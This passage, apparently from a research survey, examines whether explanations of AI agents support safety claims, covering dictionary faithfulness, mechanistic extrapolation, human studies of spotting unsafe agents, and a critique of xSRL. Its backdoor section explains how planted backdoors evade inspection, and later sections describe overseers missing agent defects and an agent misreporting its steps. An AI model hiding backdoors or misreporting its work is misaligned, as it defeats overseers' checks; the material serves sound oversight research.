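Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Each one learns a fixed list of directions in the network's activity, called features, from ordinary text and then uses them to describe activity on any other text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, show that unfamiliar text moves the activity into directions that the list covers poorly, a mismatch they call the faithfulness gap. They also prove that the extra activity the description misses lies between two multiples of the gap squared, where the multiples depend on the new text.

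Their repair rotates the list towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 samples of the network's activity on the new text. This takes less than three seconds for the two smaller language models they tested. To see whether the explanations had improved, they removed the 32 features that supposedly mattered most and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell. A larger fall means the explanation picked out features that really mattered. For GPT-2, on prompts designed to provoke false statements, the repair raised this measure from 0.737 to 0.963. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tried, the measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

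The faithfulness gap also measures faithfulness less directly than its name suggests. When Lim and colleagues closed the gap completely for GPT-2 but skipped the refitting, the removal measure fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The method requires data from the new situation, so it can help people monitor an agent after conditions have changed, but it can't support a claim about conditions that nobody has sampled.

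Tools that check explanations also do worse in unfamiliar settings. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. When applied to new subjects, models or languages, every existing detector lost at least 0.15 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the language changed. However, more than 80% of the inconsistency in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, which averaging over several runs would reduce.

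### The case for trusting a mechanism

The discussion so far treats an explanation as a predictor with a track record. Defenders of explanations can fairly object that a good one also supports predictions about new cases. An engineer who understands why a bridge stands can work out what a load it has never carried would do to it, whereas a curve fitted to past measurements of the bridge would not justify that prediction. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a thrown tennis ball. The equations of motion follow from how forces act on objects, so they apply to throws that nobody has made.

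They also give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 cm long. He reasoned that something must pollinate it and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar, though no record of known moths would have justified this. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

If an explanation of an agent were like this, ε and k would matter much less. A network may also be an easier subject than an orchid, because its weights stay the same when the situation changes. An explanation read from the weights should therefore, in principle, apply to every input.

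The best attempts at such an account concern Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a trained network holds a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network builds this plan. Certain channels mark the squares where a box will move in a given direction. The weights between these channels extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, and cut it back when it hits an obstacle. Four other separately trained networks had the same mechanism.

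This account let the researchers do things that a summary of behaviour would not. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and the account implied that longer plans would fade before they were complete. When the researchers strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level. They also worked out that the network takes short routes only because short paths join up sooner, and used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

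*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an unusual test of whether a Sokoban agent plans by searching for ways to connect boxes to targets. If it does, it should still form plans in levels where the character it controls is missing from the board, even though it can do nothing there and never saw such a level in training. The agent did form plans in these levels, but in some of them it then lost its plan completely, which the researchers could not explain.

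Broader evidence comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), in which the team tried to predict whether a language model would answer an unfamiliar question correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two limits, and researchers already knew which internal values it computed to do this. The team copied one of these values from a new question into questions the model had answered correctly. If the answers changed as the known mechanism implied, the team predicted that the model had also answered the new question correctly.

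On familiar price questions, the mechanism-based method scored 0.907 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A probe that looked for any pattern in the model's activity at the end of the question scored 0.955. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.627, but the mechanism-based method fell only to 0.856. Across ten such shifts in five tasks, the mechanism-based method was the best on eight, and it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. This is direct evidence that knowing a mechanism can help where correlations fail. The advantage was smaller when researchers knew only part of the mechanism, and in one of those cases the model's ordinary confidence in its answer scored higher (0.931 against 0.860). The method also has to run the model on each new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't certify a range of questions in advance.

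### Why a known mechanism can still mislead

Doctors have long faced this problem, because they have to apply trial results to patients unlike those in the trial. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Doctors believed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. The drugs did suppress the beats, but they also set off another mechanism that nobody suspected. In a trial of 1,827 people who had had heart attacks, 4.5% of patients on two of the drugs died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo.

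A similar surprise is possible with the Sokoban network, because the researchers could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. When they stopped the 37 channels outside the plan from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 10.5%. Doing the same to the 59 channels that hold the plan lowered it by 57.6%. The less understood channels therefore matter less on ordinary levels, but the test does not show whether this is also true on unusual ones.

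Howick and colleagues also discuss what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a mechanism to a new case, someone has to know that the same mechanism operates there. But anyone who knew that much about the new case would hardly need evidence from the old one. The problem is less severe for a network with fixed weights, because the weights stay the same in the new case, but it remains because the same weights can carry out different computations on different inputs.

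To solve this problem, Steel and *Models and mechanisms* both propose comparative process tracing. Researchers learn the whole mechanism where they can study it, then check the new case only at the stages where it is most likely to differ. For an agent that drives on ordinary roads and will soon drive in snow, they might check whether it can still detect the edge of the lane, but not retest the steering. This takes much less work than testing everything again, but it works only if they have correctly guessed where the differences will be. Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms sometimes help, but doubt that they can solve the problem in general.

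Few explanations of networks are ready to be trusted in unfamiliar situations. Biderman and colleagues point out that most work on mechanisms describes one finished model, often without checking whether a copy trained from a different random start works the same way.

### What would justify extrapolation

An account of a mechanism deserves some trust beyond the tested cases if it meets four demands:

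1. It covers the parts of the agent that matter for the claim, and experiments show how much the unexplained parts contribute.
2. It states where it stops applying. A formula for how far a steel beam bends, for example, comes with a load beyond which the steel deforms permanently and the formula fails.
3. Somebody has checked the stages of the mechanism that the new situations are most likely to disturb.
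4. It has correctly predicted what the agent does in deliberately unfamiliar cases, and the researchers wrote down these predictions before running the agent.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet by luck. The explanation and its rivals must predict different results in the test cases, and someone other than the explanation's supporters should choose those cases. If a rival gives each observed result only an even chance, ten correct predictions in a row are about 1,000 times more probable under the favoured explanation than under that rival.

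Even so, the ten successes favor the explanation only over rival explanations that somebody has thought of, and only in the kinds of unfamiliar situations that the tests included. A claim about every possible input requires stronger evidence, such as a formal proof.

### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

An explanation can pass its tests and still miss something that a person has hidden on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets anyone with the right key get any loan approved by slightly altering the application, such as by changing the last few digits of the amount. Random checks won't find the backdoor, because applications altered in the right way almost never turn up by chance.

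"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results, both of which assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One is that any classifier can have a backdoored version that is practically impossible to tell from the original by changing inputs and observing outputs. Without the key, a tester who can run the model but not look inside it will not find even one input on which the two versions differ in any practical amount of testing.

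The other result concerns inspectors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. For certain training methods, no efficient procedure can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. This rules out any practical method that produces noticeably different explanations for the two models, because inspectors could use the difference to detect the backdoor. A reassuring explanation therefore provides almost no evidence that a model is free of this kind of backdoor, since its likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

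The result that backdoors can be hidden from inspectors covers only a few simple kinds of model, such as networks with a single hidden layer, and assumes that someone has tampered with the random numbers used in training. It does not show that the large networks in current agents contain such backdoors, or that accidental faults are equally well hidden.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a further limit on the threat. If an attacker plants the behaviour only through the labels on training examples, an inspector with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out what triggers it. But some of the inspector's examples must contain the trigger, and a careful attacker can make those very hard to find.

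Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking how the company trained the model instead of looking for the backdoor afterwards. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. This would work if the bank were only renting computing power, but if it is also paying the company to decide how to train the model, there may be no agreed procedure to check against.

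## Testing whether people can recognise an unsafe agent from its explanation

An explanation that is faithful, predicts behaviour well and holds in new situations still offers no protection if its reader doesn't realise that it describes an unsafe agent. To test for this, researchers need agents whose goals or flaws they already know. They show people explanations of these agents and count how often people reach the right conclusion.

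Many studies ask people how clear or satisfying they found an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings measure only people's opinions. They recommend questions with a right answer, such as what the agent will do next, what goal it is pursuing, or what would have to change for it to act differently. Predictions of the next action are easy to check, but an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so someone who can predict the next one may not know what the goal is. Questions about goals are more useful to a safety reviewer, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal.

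### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One got rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost half a point for every step it survived, so it learned to lose a life quickly. For each question, the 100 participants saw a screenshot with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for every kind of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind.

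| What the explanation contained | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A clip of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would score 25%. This is a fair baseline because the researchers paired every screenshot with all four agents, so people could not identify the agent from the screenshot alone. The results for saliency maps and for descriptions of the next action are close enough to 25% to be due to chance.

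The agent trained to lose lives is the closest example of an unsafe agent in this study, and readers often mistook it for an ordinary one. Even with clips, they identified its goal in only 45 of 100 answers. They chose energy pills and ghosts in another 28 and survival in 21. With saliency maps, the most common answer was that it was eating dots. Readers who saw descriptions of the next action chose "survive" 144 times across all four agents and "lose a life" only 86 times, although each was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that an agent was not trying to die. A safety reviewer could easily have the same bias, since developers rarely set out to build a harmful agent.

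Readers did better with the reward forecasts, identifying this agent 50.5% of the time, but were close to chance on the other three. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so readers could recognise it by the minus sign. That clue would probably be missing for an agent that became unsafe by accident. The CoinRun agent, for example, was trained with a sensible reward for reaching the coin.

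The clips, which worked best, have a similar weakness. They come from training, where the CoinRun agent reached the coin like any well-behaved agent.

Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about descriptions of the next action, but only about 28% of those 220 answers were right. With clips, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. But readers said they understood the two kinds of explanation about equally well, so their ratings did not reveal the 24-point difference in accuracy.

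The study probably understates what careful readers could do. The typical participant finished the survey in 14 minutes, some found the instructions or explanations confusing, and the researchers included no attention checks after the introduction. The researchers also note that the agents sometimes played badly, which may have obscured the agents' goals.

### Finding a flawed agent

Olson, Khanna and colleagues got much better results with Space Invaders in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). In the game, the player moves a ship sideways and shoots at descending aliens. The researchers trained a normal agent and a flawed one that could not see its own ship. The two scored about equally well, and the researchers had rejected other flaws because people could spot them just by watching.

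Sixty participants each watched a video of both agents and said which one had a malfunction. They then studied explanations of ten moments from each agent's game and answered again. Each explanation showed the original screen next to a changed one in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently, and highlighted the changes. For half the participants, a neural network generated the changed screen. The others saw the closest match from 25 million recorded screens in which the agent really had acted differently.

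With generated screens, the number of people who picked the flawed agent rose from 17 of 30 (57%) to 27 (90%), and 18 also worked out what the agent couldn't see. With recorded screens, the number fell from 19 (63%) to 14 (47%), though a drop of that size could be chance. In the generated screens for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, which strongly hinted that its position made no difference to the agent. The recorded screens often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and sometimes the ship had moved too.

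No group answered twice without explanations. But the participants who saw recorded screens also had a second try and the same chart summarising their own notes, and they did not improve. The generated screens therefore probably caused most of the improvement among those who saw them. The task was easier than a real safety review, because participants knew that exactly one agent was flawed and chose the blind spot from a list of four. They also all judged the same pair of agents, so the result covers only one flaw.

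A later study, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), found that most of these helpful explanations were false. When researchers fed screens generated by Olson's method back to the same two agents, the agents took the action each screen was supposed to produce only 17% to 18% of the time. The screens seem to have revealed the flaw anyway because the method tends to leave unchanged whatever an agent ignores. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help readers recognise an unsafe agent if it looks different from a safe agent's explanation, but it may not look different when the agent has another kind of flaw.

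The same researchers developed a more accurate method and tested it on 81 people, including a group without explanations. Participants had to work out what mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. They averaged 0.80 correct out of 3 without explanations, 1.18 with Olson's method and 1.65 with the new one. But neither method helped them choose an agent to play for them, whether the aim was to score more points or to survive longer. People can know what an agent is trying to do and still misjudge the result. The researchers point out that people often expect the agent that lives longest to score most, whereas an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts.

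### Diagnosing a failure

Two other studies asked people to explain a failure they had already seen, and reached opposite conclusions. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) used a simulated car on a highway. Sixty non-experts, split into two groups, studied ten crashes with explanations. Both groups learned which earlier action to change, but only one learned what the car should have done instead, such as slowing down. Both then saw nine new crashes without explanations.

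The group with fuller explanations identified the action to change in 42.59% of the new crashes, compared with 42.22% for the other group. They correctly said what to do instead in 17.03%, compared with 18.5%. They felt more confident and rated their explanations more useful, but the extra detail did not help people diagnose new crashes in this study. Because every group received explanations, the study can't show whether either kind was better than none.

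In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The researchers had trained the robot in a kitchen that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object. All participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of what the robot would have needed to see to choose the right action. All participants had to pick the object and the change from two lists of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

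People with these pictures were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for people without them. The pictures helped in all four scenarios, although only 27% of people found the cause when the missing object was not essential to the recipe. Both groups took about the same average time per scenario. People with the pictures also reported more trust, although they had just watched the robot fail four times.

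| Study | Readers' task | Result with explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Name the goal | 22.5% to 53.0% | 25% by guessing |
| Olson and colleagues, generated screens | Pick the flawed agent of two | 90% | 57% before the explanations |
| Olson and colleagues, recorded screens | Pick the flawed agent of two | 47% | 63% before the explanations |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Say how to avoid a new crash | 17.0% | 18.5% with less detailed explanations |
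| Singh and colleagues | Say what had changed | 64.9% | 26.5% without explanations |

The studies differ mainly in how much readers had to work out. In the coffee study, they could compare the expected kitchen with the real one and see what was missing. In Space Invaders, they could notice that the ship never moved. Readers of a saliency map had to infer a long-term goal from a few bright patches, and those in the highway study had to apply what they had learned from old crashes to new ones. Knowing that something is wrong also helps. Singh's participants were explaining a visible failure, and Olson's knew that one agent had a fault. Safety reviewers usually have neither advantage, and they must also judge situations that the explanation doesn't cover.

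### When explanations make people accept mistakes

In research on how people use AI advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). If an explanation makes people accept more of both correct and wrong advice, they have become more trusting but no better at telling them apart.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in an experiment with 240 people, who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave them advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. Some people also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. When these verdicts agreed, seeing them raised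 acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed.

People who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts judged 66.9% of cars correctly, compared with 61.8% for people who saw neither. They improved because they accepted more advice from a system that was usually right, and they would have scored 75% by accepting all of it. If the system had been right for only 25% of cars and people had behaved the same way, seeing the explanations and verdicts would have lowered their accuracy from about 50% to 46%. Both groups accepted correct advice about 1.2 times as often as wrong advice, so their acceptance was equally weak evidence that the advice was right.

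In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed a defect when it made the automatic checks fail, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that browses the web and lists its steps. One participant believed a listed step saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained two. The researchers then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was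 right. In an earlier test, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Experience may not correct this if people never learn when they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on advice from language models. Without feedback on the right answers, people found a model that had been wrong every time as persuasive as one that had always been right. Safety reviewers may get little such feedback, because a rare fault can stay hidden for years after they approve an agent.

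Explanations are less risky when readers can check them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the explanations showed relevant passages of evidence and how each one affected the verdict. They did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, although the researchers warn that selective quotation could still mislead people. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. This reduced over-reliance, but the effect depends on the explanation containing a visible mistake.

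Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them answer first. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes that such measures have reduced over-reliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the system. It concludes that explanations need to bring in relevant outside information to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Designing a study of readers

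Like a simulatability test, a study meant to support a safety claim should include a group that sees the same footage of the agent without the explanation. It is also worth giving another group a different agent's explanations, as Mayne's team did with language models.

Half the agents should be unsafe, so that nobody can score well by approving everything, and readers should not know how many are unsafe. The unsafe agents should have many different faults, because even a thousand people judging one flawed agent provide evidence about only one flaw. By the rule used earlier for clean test records, readers would have to catch all of about 60 independently chosen unsafe agents to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 5% of such agents.

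Researchers should count missed unsafe agents separately from false alarms. A score based only on the unsafe agents that readers catch rewards people who are suspicious of everything, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out about people who check AI-assisted work. It recommends signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also applies to human monitoring of AI. Let H be the share of unsafe agents that readers flag and F the share of safe agents that they flag by mistake. Then:

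d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. d′ measures how well readers tell unsafe agents from safe ones, and c measures how reluctant they are to flag any agent. A reader who flags 95% of unsafe agents and 5% of safe ones has a d′ of 3.3, while one who guesses has a d′ of zero, however often they flag agents.

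The used-car experiment shows why both d′ and c matter. If rejecting advice counts as flagging it, d′ was about 0.31 for people who saw neither addition and about 0.38 for people who saw both, a difference that could easily be chance. But c was 0.31 for the first group and 0.56 for the second, which means that people who saw both additions were more reluctant to reject advice, with no clear gain in their ability to spot mistakes.

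A test of a claim about untested situations should have readers study explanations from one set of situations and then say whether the agent would do harm in another. Readers can keep the explanations in front of them if real reviewers would. In the coffee study, people instead used each picture to diagnose the failure it came from, which is a fair test of a tool for finding faults.

The readers should resemble the people who will make the decision. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people saw suggestions that differed from their first choice, along with written explanations. When the suggestion was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Knowledge of the subject also helps, but not always. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching.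 When the AI system gave a wrong label without explanation, tutors went wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. When it also gave written reasoning, there was no significant difference between the two groups. Experts therefore need to be tested directly, whatever their qualifications, because a study of lay readers can't show how well they would do. The xSRL user study can't show this either, nor can tests in which a language model reads another model's reasoning in place of a person.

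## A worked assessment of one claim that explanation produces safety

Most studies of explanations end once people have answered questions about them. In *xSRL* (2025), Risal Shefin's team explained an agent, used the explanation to attack it, repaired it, and asked people which version was safer. Their hypothesis is that "safety is a product of explainability". *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups of agents, whose safety it describes as "inseparable from explainability and transparency".

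### How the method works

The main task, Navigation 2, is a simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or boundary. The method has four steps:

1. **Score the actions.** Two estimators learn from the finished agent's behaviour, without access to its network. One estimates the reward still to come after taking action a in situation s. The other estimates the risk: Q_risk(s, a) = the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of any safety violations at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later violations count for less.
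2. **Draw a graph.** The program groups similar situations from recorded runs into nodes and labels them with descriptions that the user has supplied, such as "near the start". Arrows between the nodes show the agent's actions and how often each one leads where. An earlier method from the same group, CAPS, already drew such graphs. xSRL adds the average reward and risk scores to each node.
3. **Stress-test the agent.** The team picks out situations where the risk score exceeds a threshold. In 500 further runs, a hostile policy that earlier researchers had trained to cause violations takes over in a chosen share of those situations.
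4. **Override risky actions.** Whenever Q_risk for the agent's chosen action exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. The original policy stays as it was.

The team took safety policies for the override from two earlier methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF. Their third "repair", SQRL, is a different agent, trained for safety and the task together.

When the hostile policy made half of the high-risk decisions, the plain agent's safety score (the share of time it acted safely) fell by about 72%. The same attack had very little effect on the agent repaired with AdvExRL.

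### How well the graph matched the agent

The team compared the graphs with each agent over about 2,000 time steps, averaging the results from five graphs per agent.

| Agent | Actions that the graph predicted correctly | Error in risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.4% | 44.5% |
| Plain agent under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| Repaired with AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% |
| Repaired with RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% |
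| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% |

The paper's introduction reports "less than 33.5% error in risk estimation, even under adversarial attacks". Only one of the five agents meets that figure, and the average error is 46.4%. This error is a scaled average distance between two sets of risk estimates, so 33% doesn't mean that a third of the estimates are wrong. The error also doesn't measure how well the estimates match actual collisions, so a graph could score perfectly and still mark a dangerous situation as safe if the estimates it copied were wrong.

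The graph predicts actions least accurately for the repaired agents, the ones the team presents as safe. Its predictions differ from their actual actions about two thirds of the time. By the kε bound given earlier, a shift that makes some situations only about 1.5 times as common could leave such a graph wrong every time. Some of these differences may be harmless, since an agent can reach the same goal on a slightly different heading, but a reader who uses the graph to predict the agent's next move would usually be wrong.

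The graphs also indicate whether the original policy or the safety policy made a decision. They were correct 94.7% of the time for RRL-MF and 59.2% for AdvExRL. But the original policy made most of RRL-MF's decisions, so always naming the original policy might have been nearly as accurate for that agent.

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, report a better match for the plain graph in Navigation 2, where it preserved the agent's action in over 83% of nodes. The figure was 51% in a maze and 37% in a simulation of insulin dosing. However, this measure gives nodes the agent rarely visits the same weight as those it visits often.

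### What the participants understood

The team recruited 270 people, some of them second-year students at the team's own university and the rest online, and divided them into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three kinds of explanation and three repairs. Participants said what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it had chosen its action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They answered these questions for the plain agent under attack ("unsafe") and for a repaired agent ("safe"), then chose the safer of the two. The last column of the table combines the results for all three repairs.

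| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents | People who chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk scores only | 48.14% | 68.88% | 63 of 90 |
| Graph only | 60.37% | 73.7% | 76 of 90 |
| Graph with scores (xSRL) | 60.37% | 77.4% | 73 of 90 |

Adding the scores to the graph made no difference for unsafe agents. For safe agents, it added only 10 correct answers (209 of 270, compared with 199), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The team still concludes that these results confirm the advantage of combining the scores with the graph.

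The 73.7% for graph-only explanations doesn't match the paper's breakdown by repair, which gives 80% for AdvExRL, 40.2% for RRL-MF and 73.3% for SQRL, an average of 64.5%. The published version has the same discrepancy. If 64.5% is correct, the combined explanation's lead is almost 13 points, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

The 40.2% is probably a misprint. Each group gave 90 answers to these questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 comes to 40.2% (36 would be 40.0% and 37 would be 41.1%). If the true number of correct answers was 61, or 67.8%, the average would be exactly 73.7%. The smaller lead is therefore more likely to be correct.

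People who saw only the scores had trouble recognising that the agent repaired with AdvExRL was safer. Of the 30 people in this group, 12 (40%) chose it, and random guessing would produce a result that low or lower about 18% of the time. Yet the group answered 74.4% of the questions about the repaired agent correctly, more than either of the other groups that saw only scores. People could evidently answer questions about an agent's decisions without being able to tell that it was the safer one.

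### What the design cannot separate

Before answering, every participant watched three videos: the agent succeeding, the agent failing under attack, and the repaired agent succeeding under attack. Someone who ignored the explanation could therefore still say correctly that the repaired agent would reach its goal. No group saw the videos without an explanation, so the results don't show how much any of the explanations helped.

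The graphs also show the outcome, because the program draws them from finished runs. The team says that seeing success or failure in the graphs "directly influenced their choice of the safer agent". Reading the graphs is a sensible way to learn how recorded runs ended, but it doesn't test whether people can foresee harm in unrecorded situations.

The improvement in safety came from the override, which works whether or not anybody looks at the graph. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same rule on Navigation 2 and Maze, with a learned risk estimate, a threshold and a second policy but no graph. Across six simulated tasks, its method balanced successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. The RRL-MF safety policy in xSRL also comes from this method.

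Shefin's team could reply that the risk score is part of the explanation and that they trained the estimator in order to explain the agent. If so, something built for explanation did contribute to safety. But the override only compares a number with a threshold, which requires no human understanding. On this reading, "safety is a product of explainability" means little more than that a good risk estimate can help prevent accidents.

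The stress test also favours the repair, because the same risk score determines where the hostile policy attacks and where the override steps in. If the estimator wrongly rates a situation as safe, neither the attack nor the override occurs there, so the test can't reveal the mistake. AdvExRL has a further advantage because its safety policy learned to behave as differently as possible from a hostile policy, and the hostile policy used in the attack comes from the same earlier work.

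It's also unclear how far the attack reveals faults in the agent. A careful driver will crash if a passenger seizes the wheel on a mountain road, which mainly shows that the road is dangerous. The test is relevant if someone might take control of the agent, but less relevant to whether the agent would choose a dangerous action by itself.

Le and colleagues later showed that a graph can look reassuring when many problems remain. They used a program called a model checker to search the graph for routes to unsafe states. With the override on, the checker found none in Navigation 2 or Maze. A direct search of the agent's behaviour still found 57 suspected violations in Navigation 2 and 63 in Maze, compared with 86 and 94 without the override. They conclude that the override may help a policy pass a safety check it should fail.

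The search counted a violation whenever the risk estimate exceeded a threshold, so these were not necessarily collisions. It also altered situations artificially to make them less familiar, so the agent might never reach some of them. Even so, the result does not support treating a clean graph as proof of safety. An override can also fail after the estimator correctly detects a risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Some other overrides, of the kind that *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on, come from a formal model instead of a learned estimate.

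### What the work does support

The research better supports the more modest claim that explanations can direct testing towards weak points. The graph helped the team choose where to attack, and the attack did a lot of damage. The team did not attack randomly chosen situations for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Le and colleagues provide some of the missing comparisons. When they replaced the graph with one made by a standard clustering method, which matched the agent's actions less often, the model checker found two violations in Navigation 2 and none in Maze or insulin dosing. With the original graph, it found between 5 and 11 in each task. This suggests that a more faithful summary helps find more faults.

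The direct search used both the risk estimates and a measure of how unfamiliar a situation was. Limited to 100 runs, it found more suspected violations in Navigation 2 and Maze than a search guided by risk alone or by unfamiliarity alone. In insulin dosing, the risk-only search found the most, but they were closer to cases already on record. None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of a person reading the graph.

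Explanations can also help trace a failure after it happens. Shefin and colleagues developed an automated method that follows a fault as it spreads through a group of agents, and it correctly identified the first agent to fail in 88.2% to 99.4% of tests. The method assumes each run has only one original failure. An engineer who knows which agent failed first knows where to start a repair, but still has to test whether the repair works.

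### A study that could decide the question

To find out whether explanations lead to safer agents, researchers could ask engineers to repair the same faulty agents with different information.

| Group | Information given to the engineers |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Recordings, a simulator, and the graph with its reward and risk scores |
| Risk score | Recordings, a simulator, and a list of the situations with the highest risk scores |
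| Ordinary testing | Recordings and a simulator |

All three groups should have the same working hours, the same number of simulated runs and the same permitted repairs. Everyone could use the same override, which would rely on the risk estimator even in the group that never saw its scores. Any extra runs needed to draw the graph should count toward the explanation group's limit. Otherwise that group might do better simply because it had more data.

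*RICE* (2024), which uses explanations to improve agents, offers a model for further controls. It compares the moments its explanation marks as critical with random moments, and its repairs with just continuing the agent's training. A fourth group in the new study could receive a graph with its risk scores shuffled among the nodes. If this group did as well as the explanation group, the graph's usefulness would not depend on the real scores.

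The agents should have a variety of faults, including some that the risk estimator misses, because those are where a graph has the best chance of beating a list of scores. For example, an engineer might notice that a node marked as low-risk leads straight towards an obstacle.

A separate team should build the final test with new layouts, starting points and goals, and keep it secret until the repairs are complete. The test should count actual collisions instead of relying on the estimator that guided some of the repairs. It should also check that the agent still does its job, because an agent could avoid collisions by not moving. A repair might count as successful if the agent collides in fewer than 1% of the new runs and reaches the goal in at least 90%.

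Suppose 50% of engineers in the risk-score group would achieve this, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70% with an explanation. If each engineer repairs one agent, the number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

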